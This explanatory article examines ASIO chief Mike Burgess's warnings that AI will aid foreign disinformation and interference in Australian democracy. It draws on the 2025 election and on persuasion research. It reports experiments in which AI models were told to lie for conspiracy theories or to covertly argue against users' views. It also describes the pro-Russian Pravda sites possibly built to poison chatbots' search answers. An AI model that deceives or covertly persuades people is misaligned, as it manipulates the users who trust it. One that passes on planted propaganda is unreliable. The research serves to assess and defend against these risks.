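# Mike Burgess on AI-enabled disinformation and foreign interference in Australian democracy

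## Who Mike Burgess is and what ASIO means by foreign interference

As Australia's Director-General of Security, Mike Burgess heads the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service. Since 2020 he has given a yearly public speech, the Annual Threat Assessment, on the dangers ASIO sees to Australia, and secret interference by foreign governments has been a regular theme. In the *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* (2025), he said artificial intelligence would help foreign states spy and interfere, and would enable disinformation and deepfakes (fabricated or altered recordings and images of people) that erode trust in institutions. How seriously to take this warning depends partly on what he means by interference and on how foreign states interfered without AI.

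Burgess's background is in the technical side of intelligence. He graduated in electrical engineering in 1988 and in 1995 joined what was then the Defence Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, according to Wikipedia's *Mike Burgess (intelligence chief)*. He had answered "a weird geeky-sounding advertisement" in a newspaper, he recalled in *Statement from Mike Burgess on appointment as Director-General of Security* (2019). After 18 years there he left for the private sector, first as chief information security officer at the telecommunications company Telstra and then as a consultant. He returned in December 2017 to run the agency, by then called the Australian Signals Directorate. In August 2019 he was appointed to replace the retiring Duncan Lewis at ASIO, SBS reported in *From answering a 'geeky-sounding' newspaper ad to ASIO spy boss*. He has led ASIO since that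 September and is the 14th person to do so, according to the Lowy Institute's *ASIO Director-General of Security, Mike Burgess, to deliver 2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025).

The government reappointed Burgess for another five years in June 2024, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Reappointment of Mike Burgess AM as Director-General of Security* (2024). He was still in office on 11 September 2026, when Intelligence Online's *Mike Burgess, indétrônable gardien du temple d'une sécurité australienne sous tension* (2026) described his second term as far from restful. There has been no report of his departure since, so he appears to still hold the post in December 2026.

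### What ASIO may investigate, and why its head gives speeches

The ASIO Act limits the service to seven "heads of security", which Burgess listed in 2025: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence (including terrorism), sabotage, attacks on the country's defence system, the stirring up of violence between communities, and serious threats to the border. He described the first three as already "flashing red". False information is not on the list, so a lie about a candidate falls within ASIO's remit only if it involves one of the seven, most obviously when a foreign power is secretly behind it.

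*Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (The Strategist, 2026) recalls that heads of ASIO rarely spoke outside closed-door briefings before 2020. Burgess explained why he was changing this in his first annual threat assessment, published as *ASIO director-general's annual threat assessment* (The Strategist, 2020). He wanted to get away from the bureaucratic language of annual reports, and he said he personally believed in "the power of sunlight and transparency". Unlike many other intelligence agencies, ASIO uses its powers to investigate fellow Australians, and he seems to have thought the public deserved some explanation of why.

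Burgess knows that foreign intelligence services are also listening. In June 2026 he said ASIO officers had borrowed an Australian official's phone, rung the foreign spy who had been cultivating him, and told her to stop. They then raised the matter with her service. Burgess added that he was confirming it now in case the service had not told its own government. So the speeches are partly warnings and partly recruitment advertisements, and Burgess chooses the cases. He usually leaves out the country and the names to protect ASIO's methods, its officers and sometimes innocent people. That is reasonable for a security service, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the stories.

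### Foreign interference, disinformation and misinformation

All states try to influence decisions that matter to them, and Burgess said in 2020 that this is of no concern when they do it openly. An ambassador who openly lobbies a minister, for example, is doing his job. Influence becomes a concern when it involves secrecy, deception, corruption or threats.

A fuller definition appears in the Australian Electoral Commission's *Election Security Environment Overview* (2025), a January 2025 paper on the threats that concern the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that advises the Electoral Commissioner. It has two parts, and an activity must satisfy both:

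- There is a link to a foreign power. The power carries out the activity, directs it or subsidises it, or somebody else acts on its behalf or in active collaboration with it.
- The activity either involves a threat to a person, or is clandestine or deceptive and also detrimental to Australia's interests.

Intimidating a single migrant in Melbourne can therefore count as foreign interference because of the threat alone, while a secret payment to a political campaign would have to meet the tests of concealment and harm. Neither part of the definition requires a false statement.

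Disinformation and misinformation, by contrast, involve falsehood. The taskforce defines disinformation as false information that somebody spreads deliberately to deceive or mislead people for a malicious or deceptive end. Misinformation is false, misleading or deceptive information that people spread through ignorance or error, or without meaning to deceive. Doctored images and made-up news articles can count as misinformation if the person sharing them believes them.

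Suppose a post on a local Facebook page the night before an election falsely tells voters in one suburb that their polling place has closed. If a resident misread a notice and wanted to help, the post is misinformation. If a campaign volunteer invented it to keep the other side's voters at home, it is disinformation and a matter for the electoral authorities and perhaps the police, but it is not foreign interference because no foreign power is involved. If a foreign intelligence officer paid somebody to run the page under a false local identity and supplied the text, the post is both disinformation and foreign interference. Voters cannot tell which case it is from the post, because the wording is the same in all three. Telling them apart takes evidence about money, instructions and identity, which is the sort of evidence a security service collects.

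According to the Australian Electoral Commission paper, "most disinformation does not involve a foreign power". The paper gives no count, but the claim is easy to believe because parties, activists and cranks at home have their own motives for spreading disinformation. A foreign embassy that posts a false claim under its own name is a harder case. It is not acting secretly, but it may well be acting deceptively, and the definition does not make clear how to treat it.

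### The election plot that Burgess disclosed in 2022

Burgess gave his most detailed account of interference in an Australian election in a speech in February 2022, a federal election year. The New Daily's *ASIO director-general tells of agency foiling foreign attempt to interfere in election* (2022) reported that ASIO had recently detected and disrupted a plot in the lead-up to an election in Australia. Burgess would not say which state or territory it concerned or which country was behind it.

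The person at the top, whom Burgess called the puppeteer, was wealthy and had "direct and deep connections" to a foreign state and its intelligence services. The puppeteer hired an employee to run interference operations and supplied hundreds of thousands of dollars for operating expenses through an offshore bank account. One measure of the employee's performance was success in secretly shaping the jurisdiction's politics to suit the foreign power. Burgess likened the arrangement to a start-up company.

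The employee then looked for people likely to stand in the election. Some already supported the foreign government's interests, and others seemed open to inducement. The employee used relationships with politicians, political staff and journalists to choose among them. The employee and the puppeteer then worked out how to advance the chosen candidates through generous support, favourable stories in foreign-language news outlets and other help.

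The candidates did not know about the plan. The foreign government's involvement would have become visible only after some of them had won, and perhaps only in part. They would have received directions to hire particular staff, who were in fact its agents. Those agents would have passed information back and might have influenced how the member voted. The candidates' ignorance was presumably useful to the plotters, since someone who believes the support comes from ordinary well-wishers has nothing to confess and no reason to refuse it.

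Burgess said that ASIO's intervention "ensured the plan was not executed, and harm was avoided". The New Daily's report mentions no arrest or expulsion and does not describe the intervention, so it is hard to judge how close the plot came to working. ASIO stopped it at the planning stage, and the sums and methods show what the plotters intended but not what they could have achieved.

Burgess described the plot nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it relied on money, personal contacts and an understanding of local politics rather than AI. It may not have needed disinformation either, since the favourable stories that Burgess said the plotters meant to place could have been true. The scheme was foreign interference because it was secretly directed from abroad. Better tools for producing text or video might have made the stories cheaper to produce, but the plan depended much more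 on finding suitable candidates and putting agents in their offices.

### Pressure on diaspora communities

The plotters cared about the foreign-language press because diaspora communities read it. These communities, people in Australia with family or cultural ties to another country, include voters and potential candidates, and some foreign governments still see them as theirs to control. In his first speech, Burgess described a "sleeper" agent who lived quietly in Australia for years, building community and business links, before he began to inform on expatriate dissidents. The dissidents in Australia and their relatives overseas were then harassed.

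His more recent speeches have focused on what he calls coerced repatriation, in which a foreign state puts so much pressure on a person that they see no alternative to leaving the country. He distinguishes this from forced repatriation, in which the state physically removes them. Burgess said in February 2025 that ASIO knew of at least four countries that had plotted coerced repatriations in Australia. One target was a dual national who had lived in Australia for many years and refused to go back to face old allegations. The foreign authorities secretly paid Australian businesses and members of his local community to track him down. An official telephoned him at all hours. The regime threatened his wife, parents, friends and former classmates until they too urged him to return, and it seized his family's savings and assets overseas.

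By June 2026 ASIO's count of countries had risen from at least four to at least five, according to the speech Gunaratna reprinted in *The changing Australian threat landscape* (2026). The National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) is the official notice of the speech. The rise need not mean that the practice is spreading, because both figures are minimums and include only what ASIO has discovered. Burgess called one unnamed country extremely active. In 2023 its pressure drove at least eight people to leave Australia and return to the country where they were born. Five were Australian citizens or permanent residents, and three never came back. He feared that this was a fraction of the true number, because most victims are too frightened to report it.

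He also described a man whom a foreign regime had pressed for ten years to return over unspecified corruption allegations. An official posing as a tourist came to Australia to escort him back but failed. The regime then detained and interrogated his relatives overseas. When a family member flew out from Australia to settle the matter, officials questioned the relative for hours and would let them go home only in exchange for a promise to stay in phone contact and report on the man. Other regimes, or their agents, work through Australian private investigators and lawyers, who may not ask who the client really is, and Burgess told them that ignorance was no excuse.

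This pressure matters to elections because, according to Burgess, it reaches well beyond the person who receives the phone calls. Others in the community hear of it, conclude that the foreign government can reach them too, and become careful about what they say. In 2025 he spoke of self-censorship, "disengagement from political activities" and a culture of fear. In 2026 he said that coerced repatriations stifle free speech and undermine participation in political discourse. A person who stays away from a rally or decides not to join a party for this reason has lost part of their political life, even if nobody has spread false information.

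Burgess doesn't estimate how many people hold back in this way, and an estimate would be hard to produce because those most affected are the least likely to answer a survey. The mechanism is plausible even with few cases. Eight departures in a year is a small number in a country with millions of migrants, but each could frighten many people who know the family.

Ahead of the 2025 federal election, Burgess listed ways a foreign regime might try to meddle, including pressuring diaspora groups, directing foreign-language newspapers and spreading disinformation on social media.

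### Politicians as targets

Foreign powers can also target politicians directly. In his first speech, Burgess named parliamentarians and their staff, at every level of government, among the likely targets. In February 2024 he disclosed that a former Australian politician had "sold out" the country to help a foreign regime, as Caines reported in *Foreign intelligence service has Australia as its priority target*. In 2026 he mentioned "attempts to manipulate our democracy" among the operations he could not discuss.

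A case from outside ASIO is easier to examine because officials described it at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question departments about their spending and conduct. On 6 March 2026 an unnamed federal parliamentarian reported that attackers had taken over the WhatsApp accounts of the parliamentarian and three staff members. Mike Webb, chief information officer of the Department of Parliamentary Services, explained the method, as Shteyman reported in *MP's messaging account hacked by 'foreign state actor'*. The attackers had WhatsApp send a genuine verification code to the victim's device, then messaged the victim to ask for it. They used the code to log in and link a device of their own, after which, Webb said, "they essentially become that person from a communication perspective".

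Webb said the evidence suggested a foreign state actor, which he did not name, and that Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had warned of the same kind of attack. The accounts were in use on both personal and department-managed devices, according to SBS's *WhatsApp hack on politician revealed, amid onslaught of attempted cyber attacks*. The department responded by blocking the desktop version of WhatsApp on the parliamentary network. The block lasted a weekend according to SBS, almost a week according to ACS's *Federal MP's WhatsApp account hacked by state actor*, and months according to a caption to Shteyman's report.

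Whether this was foreign interference or espionage depends on what the attackers wanted. It was espionage if they meant to read the parliamentarian's messages, but it would fit the definition of interference if they meant to write to colleagues, journalists or constituents in the parliamentarian's name. Any false message they sent would then be disinformation from an account that its recipients had reason to trust. Neither Shteyman nor SBS reported that the attackers sent any false messages. As Webb described it, the trick required only that someone hand over a code when asked.

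## What Burgess says AI adds to disinformation and interference

Burgess has said little in public about AI and disinformation, usually a sentence or two in a speech about something else. His fullest statement came on 24 April 2024 at the National Press Club, in a speech mainly about encrypted messaging. He called AI "HOT: equal parts Hype, Opportunity and Threat". By hype he meant the "yawning chasm" between what AI could do at the time and what its promoters claimed. Burgess (2024) described the threat as "a step change in adversary capability". Extremists overseas were already asking a commercial AI program for advice on building weapons, and he expected the volume of espionage to rise. He spent one sentence on foreign interference, saying AI would allow foreign intelligence services to run "more prolific, more credible and more effective disinformation campaigns".

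He did not mention elections in that speech. He spoke at a social media summit in Adelaide in October 2024, and returned to AI in his Annual Threat Assessment in February 2025. He said AI would enable disinformation and deepfakes that can "promote false narratives, undermine factual information and erode trust in institutions". This was part of ASIO's security outlook to 2030, which Burgess said charted broad trends and did not predict particular events. He admitted that ASIO's forecasts "are not always 100% right". Much later in the speech, he promised to act against meddling in that year's federal election. He mentioned disinformation on social media there but not AI, so reports that he warned of AI meddling in the election combine two separate passages.

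In the Lowy Lecture at Sydney Town Hall on 4 November 2025, Burgess spoke of AI's potential "to take online radicalisation and disinformation to entirely new levels", as Shvets and Scherer reported for SBS in *Australia's spy boss warned of a Russian threat*. The remark was again brief. In the Lowy Institute's timed outline, *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), the whole passage on the internet, social media and AI takes less than a minute.

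The Annual Threat Assessment of June 2026 contains no warning about AI and disinformation. Burgess referred briefly to attempts to manipulate Australian democracy, but he mentioned AI only once in the speech, as a tool that ASIO itself is adopting. This account relies on Gunaratna's reprint, since the official notice from the National Intelligence Community is only a short summary, which doesn't mention AI either. The phrases that Jose quoted for Reuters the next day match the reprint. The omission is probably not a retraction, because Burgess was speaking six months after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach, and terrorism took up much of the speech.

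The Press Club sentence is therefore his most specific statement. It combines three claims, because a prolific campaign may not be credible and a credible one may not change anyone's mind.

### More disinformation

The easiest part of the forecast to accept is that AI will increase the volume of disinformation. A covert campaign needs people to write posts, translate them, run accounts and answer replies, so the number of staff a foreign service can hire limits its output. Language models remove much of that limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while AI models averaged 294 words with a delay of less than a second. An operator can also run many copies of a model at once. The paper cites reports that covert influence operations now use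 AI to hold text conversations with members of the public.

Russia's Pravda network has published more than six million articles, largely by reposting existing propaganda, so operators could already publish at high volume without AI that can write. But publishing more does not necessarily mean reaching more people, since a new account with no followers can post all day without being seen. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of content differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those people, and that platforms' identity checks may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

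*Disinformation*, a review of the "year of elections" by the British security research centre CREST, reports one researcher's judgement that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda. That judgement concerns 2024 and much weaker models, so it is little guide to what a foreign service could do now. It does suggest that a surge in AI-amplified propaganda had not arrived when Burgess first predicted it.

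### More convincing disinformation

AI can make content look genuine, as in a deepfake. It can also make the supposed author look genuine by producing fluent, idiomatic English under a local name, without the clumsy phrasing that used to give foreign operators away.

Readers are poor at catching false statements in fluent text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, checked nearly half a million claims made by chatbots in political conversations. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded people most but tended to become less accurate as they became denser. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener felt lied to (0.05).

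In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it, and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated it as more informative. Later corrections reversed the effect, and people who had been misled repeated little of the misinformation in mock social media posts. Telling the model to use only accurate information removed most of its power to mislead, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Such refusals offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service, which can pick a model that doesn't refuse.

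The deepfakes Burgess mentioned are a different problem from text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, but a fake recording works by seeming to prove that something happened. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe, released two days before the vote, only has to be believed for two days. Corrections worked in Costello's experiments, but the researchers could deliver them to everyone they had misled, and a campaign under attack could not count on doing that.

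One result from Hackenburg's group suggests that a covert operator faces a trade-off. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, people found it more human, but it lost its lead over the best debaters. An operator posing as a retired teacher in Brisbane cannot send 300 words in a second. Slowing down would remove that lead, but the operator would still have the equal of a champion debater at almost no cost.

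### Whether it changes minds

"More effective" is the claim that matters most for democracy, and the evidence on it has grown quickly since 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

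The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Some had won places through a tournament with more than a thousand entrants, and the debaters included four world champions, who could choose the issues as a group and prepare in advance. The best performers could win £1,000. The AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
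| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters did not improve significantly after coaching against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers attribute the AI's lead mainly to the number of checkable claims it made, which was about 37 per conversation and fell to about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

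These are large effects for a single conversation, but they mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

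A larger difficulty in applying these results to a foreign campaign is that the participants had agreed to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary life, in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

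Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The difference may partly reflect how rarely people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and a foreign operator cannot make them discuss it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. One point could still decide a marginal seat, but only if a large share of its voters spent two months using a chatbot that a foreign power controlled.

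Neither study tested a foreign campaign. Participants did not encounter a network of fake locals who all seemed to agree, or a deepfake of a candidate, and the researchers measured opinions and small donations, not votes. Most propaganda also arrives as a post or a video rather than a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message from the same model, so results from conversations probably overstate how persuasive a campaign built on posts would be. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. A foreign service that can get people talking to an AI model would have a more persuasive tool than the advertisements political parties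 usually pay for.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now get this technology, yet there is still no evidence of it working outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that influence in the real world may be much harder to achieve than persuasion in a conversation. However, covert operators try not to leave evidence, and a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is a stronger argument against large effects than against small ones. It is plausible that AI makes persuasion "more effective" in individual conversations, but this has not yet been shown for whole campaigns.

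### Tailored approaches to individuals

Burgess also predicted that AI would help foreign services tailor their approaches to individuals. In the Press Club speech he recalled a foreign intelligence team that had groomed Australians on a professional networking site with a "cookie-cutter, one-size-fits-all pitch". He said AI would probably allow "much more bespoke, personalised social engineering", which means deceiving people into revealing information or doing something. It would also help adversaries search large datasets for vulnerable people. In 2025 he added that "deeper online pools of personal data" would be open to foreign services.

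A recruiter who wants to approach 500 public servants can read only a few of their profiles closely, but a model can go through all 500, pick out those who seem short of money or resentful at work, and draft a different message to each. The same method could help a regime find a dissident who has moved house, which some regimes now pay private investigators to do.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt the value of tailoring messages. They found that AI messages changed political attitudes, but that tailoring them to the recipient added little to the effect of one generic message. However, they were testing political persuasion, and a spy recruiting sources doesn't need to change anyone's politics. The spy's operation succeeds if one official with a security clearance replies, even if 499 other people ignore the message.

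The spy in the case Burgess disclosed in June 2026 did not need AI. Posing as a consultant, she approached an official online and paid for two reports on relations with Pacific countries. She then offered money for inside information on AUKUS, the submarine and defence technology pact with Britain and the United States. The official became suspicious and reported it. Burgess described professional networking sites as a cheap and low-risk way to recruit, and he did not mention AI.

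### The pro-Russian influencers

In the Lowy Lecture, Burgess said that ASIO had recently found links between pro-Russian influencers in Australia and an overseas media organisation that "almost certainly receives direction from Russian intelligence". The influencers hid their connection to Moscow and used social media to post "vitriolic, polarising commentary" on anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches. He said they aimed to "turn hot-button issues into burning issues", as SBS News reported in *'Little did they know'* (2025).

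Burgess called it "almost certain" that Russia directed the media organisation, but only "likely" that Moscow instructed the influencers. SBS News used stronger wording than he did, reporting that the influencers were "almost certainly" receiving directives from the Kremlin.

None of the published quotations connects the influencers with AI. In the Lowy Institute's outline of the lecture, Burgess's remarks on AI come about nine minutes before the section on Russia begins. The influencers may have used AI to write or translate posts, but Burgess is not on record as saying so. Nor is he on record as linking AI to another case in the lecture, a strain of extremist propaganda that appeared to come from a terrorist group but that ASIO suspected a hostile state had produced.

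The influencers case also fits "disinformation" only loosely. Angry commentary on a real protest can be sincere opinion, and Burgess objected to the hidden link to a foreign power. Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos told Shvets and Scherer that autocratic states concentrate on "influence, not lies", using ideas such as patriotism and belonging. Real Australians with real followers are valuable for that purpose, and they are what AI is least able to supply. Software could make such people more productive, but a foreign service would still have to find them and win them over.

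### Critics of the warnings

Some Australian commentators think Burgess exaggerates. Pearls and Irritations' *ASIO's Mike Burgess and a lust for the limelight* (2025) accuses him of "lurid half stories" and "a fragility with evidence". It objects in particular that he refers to countries and a traitorous politician without naming them, which leaves the public to suspect everyone. Sutton (2025), in *From spy chief to sociologist*, is more measured. He is glad that Burgess speaks in public and accepts that most intelligence must stay secret, but argues that claims about society at large should come with evidence. Burgess had said that trust in institutions was declining, but Sutton cites OECD data showing that Australians' trust rose between 2021 and 2023, and a national survey showing that trust in government rose from 2024 to 2025.

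This criticism is relevant to Burgess's AI warning because he expects deepfakes to reduce trust, among other harms. The figures count against his background claim that trust was already falling, for which he offered no figures of his own, but they do not refute a forecast that runs to 2030. He also never said how much more disinformation he expected, or by when, so his forecast would be hard to disprove.

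His defenders say he has good reasons both to speak publicly and to withhold details. Corera, Bassi and Taylor (2025), in *ASIO's step-up in warning frequency means we are less secure*, say his warnings are "not hyperbole". They argue that ASIO depends on the trust of the communities it protects, and that public warnings deter foreign services. Burgess said the states he accused of being willing to kill dissidents in Australia "know who I'm talking about", according to The Qldr's *Three nations on notice after assassination revelations* (2025). In 2026, to protect investigations and prosecutions, he withheld the names of two men linked to arson attacks on Jewish sites.

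Independent oversight is a weaker reply than it first appears because it does not help the public judge whether a forecast about AI is any good. Burgess told the Press Club that the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who has powers like those of a royal commission, oversees ASIO's access to communications for "legality and propriety". That is a real check on whether ASIO breaks the law.

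Secrecy is also partly a choice, since Corera and colleagues point out that the ASIO Act expressly allows the Director-General to communicate intelligence. ASIO publicly named Iran over the arson attacks, and Burgess said that one organiser's Iranian backers lost their enthusiasm for him afterwards. That supports the case for public warnings and shows that ASIO can sometimes name a country. Disinformation should be easier to disclose than most of what ASIO investigates, because its makers want people to see it. ASIO could publish a fake video or a set of AI-written posts and name the state behind them without explaining how it knew.

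## ASIO and the election taskforce at the 2025 federal election

The federal election of 3 May 2025 was Australia's first since generative AI came into wide use, so it was an early test of Burgess's warnings. ASIO was one of eight agencies in the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce. ASIO itself has said very little about foreign interference in that election, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the taskforce, journalists and researchers.

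### How the taskforce works

The government set up the taskforce in June 2018, before five federal by-elections on 28 July. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, had requested the taskforce because it feared a repeat of the attacks that crashed the online census in 2016, according to SBS's *Anti-meddling task force set up ahead of Australian by-elections*. The Department of Home Affairs led it at first, and the main concern was cyber attacks. The AEC now chairs it, and its work also covers physical threats and disinformation.

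The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *Terms of Reference* (2025), dated 14 February, set out its rules for the 2025 election. Alongside ASIO and the AEC, its members include the federal police, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Office of National Intelligence, Home Affairs, the department responsible for communications, and AUSTRAC, which tracks suspicious money. In a case like the 2022 plot, AUSTRAC might notice the offshore payments, ASIO might know who the puppeteer was, and the AEC would know which candidates had nominated.

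A board of senior officials, chaired by a deputy electoral commissioner, oversees the taskforce. The board also includes officials from four more departments, including Foreign Affairs and Trade and Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Electoral Commissioner receives the agencies' combined advice on anything that may damage the "real or perceived integrity" of an election. The advice covers perceptions because even a false rumour that someone had tampered with the count could do harm.

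The taskforce has no powers of its own. When it learns of a threat, it passes the information to whichever agency can legally act. It does not run the election, and it has no say in electoral procedures or regulatory decisions. The AEC does not regulate truth in political communication, so if a party lies about its opponent's tax policy, neither body can do much.

The terms of reference define interference as an action intended to affect or disrupt electoral processes or outcomes. Action by a foreign actor must also be deceptive, clandestine or coercive, while action by a domestic actor must be illegal. The Australian Electoral Commission's current web page on the taskforce uses a narrower definition that covers only foreign governments and their proxies.

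### ASIO's part in it

The terms of reference give ASIO no special role. Like the other members, ASIO collects and assesses information under its own legal authority, shares it, refers threats to agencies that can respond, and acts on threats within its remit. One of ASIO's deputy directors-general sits on the board, but Burgess does not. A separate Electoral Integrity Intelligence Forum coordinates help from the intelligence agencies and reports to the board.

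ASIO therefore doesn't need the taskforce's permission to investigate a foreign operation or to warn a candidate. Telling the public is harder. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *EIAT Communication Protocol* (2025) allows an individual agency to make an announcement within its remit, but it also sets out how the board should decide whether voters need to know. The board considers several factors, none of them decisive on its own: how severe the incident is, whether it could affect a result, how confident officials are about who was responsible, and whether an announcement would harm an investigation or foreign relations.

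The protocol acknowledges that an announcement during the campaign could influence the election, and that staying silent could too. If the board revealed a week before polling day that a foreign power was secretly helping a candidate, the candidate might lose even if they hadn't known about the help. The board could reasonably decide to wait, so its silence during a campaign is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

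### The January overview and Burgess's pledge

The protocol was one of three documents that the taskforce released in January, along with a guide for candidates and an overview of threats, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce publishes important information* (2025). In the overview, which the Commission published, the taskforce named generative AI as a means of producing false narratives, fake images and deepfake audio and video. It listed this under misinformation and disinformation rather than foreign interference, and said there that most disinformation involves no foreign power. It also wrote that attempts to interfere in Australia's democratic processes are common but successful interference is not.

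Burgess was more emphatic a month later, in his speech of 19 February. He said ASIO had already set up specialist teams and operations to work with the AEC, and promised that if a foreign regime tried to meddle, "we will know. And we will act."

The methods he named there were pressure on diaspora groups, direction of foreign-language newspapers and disinformation on social media. These are old methods that don't require AI, and he did not mention AI. He also included "any of the other tactics sometimes seen overseas", which is broad enough to cover it.

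No security service can be sure of detecting everything, so the pledge makes more sense as a warning to foreign services, which might hesitate if they expected to be caught. Voters could not check the pledge, because an operation that ASIO missed completely would look the same to them as no operation.

### AI in the campaign

The taskforce ran exercises before the election and met daily once the formal campaign began on 31 March, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *2025 federal election report* (2025). The AEC noticed generative AI in political messaging and advertising, and the best-documented examples came from Australian parties.

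Labor posted an AI-generated video of an injured cat that takes its Medicare card to a clinic and later reads a newspaper headline saying Medicare is at risk under Peter Dutton, the Liberal leader. The Liberals used Tim Cheese, an AI-generated mouse already popular on TikTok, according to Hunter Valley News' *Labor and Liberals post weird AI videos to target young voters*. The Liberals' most-watched TikTok, a scene from *The Grinch* with an AI-altered voice, has had 2.8 million views, according to an analysis carried by NZCity. Voters might dispute the cat video's partisan headline, but nobody would mistake the video for footage of a real event.

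There is less evidence of AI that was meant to deceive. Lisa Main, a communications consultant writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2025), mentioned one deepfake of Dutton on Chinese social media and called the arrival of deepfakes "underwhelming". She also cited the detection company Cyabra, which found that roughly one in five of the accounts it analysed on X discussing the election were fake and used AI-generated images. That is a high proportion, but it does not show whether many voters read the accounts or who ran them. A foreign state, an Australian activist or a spammer could have run them.

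The AEC's public register of disinformation about the electoral process had nine entries by the end of the election. Maley's *Managing electoral disinformation* lists all nine, and none concerns a deepfake. One was a video that supposedly showed an AEC official rubbing out votes. The footage was real, so the false claim did not require AI. It came from the 2023 New South Wales state election, which the AEC did not run, and the official was filling in paperwork. The register covers only claims about how elections work, so it would not have included a fake recording of a candidate. However, Maley also concludes that no false claim of any kind had a substantial effect on the overall result.

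No study appears to have measured how much of the campaign's material was AI-generated, or how much of that was foreign. *Patterns in TikTok Campaigning by the Major Parties* (Bruns, 2025) summarises research by Susan Grantham that collected 289 TikTok posts from Labor and 112 from the Greens, but these counts include all posts, however the parties made them. QUT's *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (2026) describes a study that gathered advertisements directly from voters' phones and found misleading claims and covert campaigning, neither of which requires AI.

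Maley cites a survey of more than 7,000 people during March and April 2025, in which at least two-thirds said they had already encountered false or misleading election information. The survey measured what voters believed they saw, and many of them may have been thinking of ordinary campaign exaggeration.

### Pravda Australia and the chatbots

The clearest suspected foreign operation of the campaign was a website called Pravda Australia, one of roughly 180 in the pro-Russian Pravda network. It began publishing in November 2024 and greatly increased its output in mid-March, two weeks before the Prime Minister called the election. In *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election*, Lavoipierre and Workman (2025) counted more than 6,300 stories, with up to 155 published a day. About 40 per cent of the stories focused on Australia.

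Nearly all were copies. About a quarter reproduced Telegram posts by Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer who had been living in the Russian consulate in Sydney since January 2023 to avoid arrest over an alleged assault. He said he hadn't known the site was using his posts.

The taskforce told the ABC that the site had very little traffic. Its Telegram channel had fewer than ten subscribers, and fewer than ten posts on X had linked to the site in the previous month. Some researchers think it was written for chatbots rather than people.

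A chatbot can pick up propaganda from the web text used to train its underlying model. Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question, and may summarise propaganda they find there. Developers may know to distrust a Russian state outlet but fail to filter out the same article on an unfamiliar site with "Australia" in its name. Publishing the article on many sites makes it more likely that a crawler or a search will find it.

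Training a new model takes months, so stories published from mid-March could hardly have been in the training data of the chatbots Australians were using by 3 May. Any effect on the election would almost certainly have come through web search.

Researchers disagree about whether the network was built for this purpose. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation, told the ABC that it appeared to exist "solely" to affect chatbots. Guillaume Kuster of the research company CheckFirst told Shvets and Scherer that researchers could not conclude this, although Pravda content had turned up in chatbots' answers. John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, boasted that his own websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". The ABC treated this as confirmation of the theory, but Dougan's claim was not about the Pravda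 network, and propagandists have good reason to exaggerate their success to whoever pays them.

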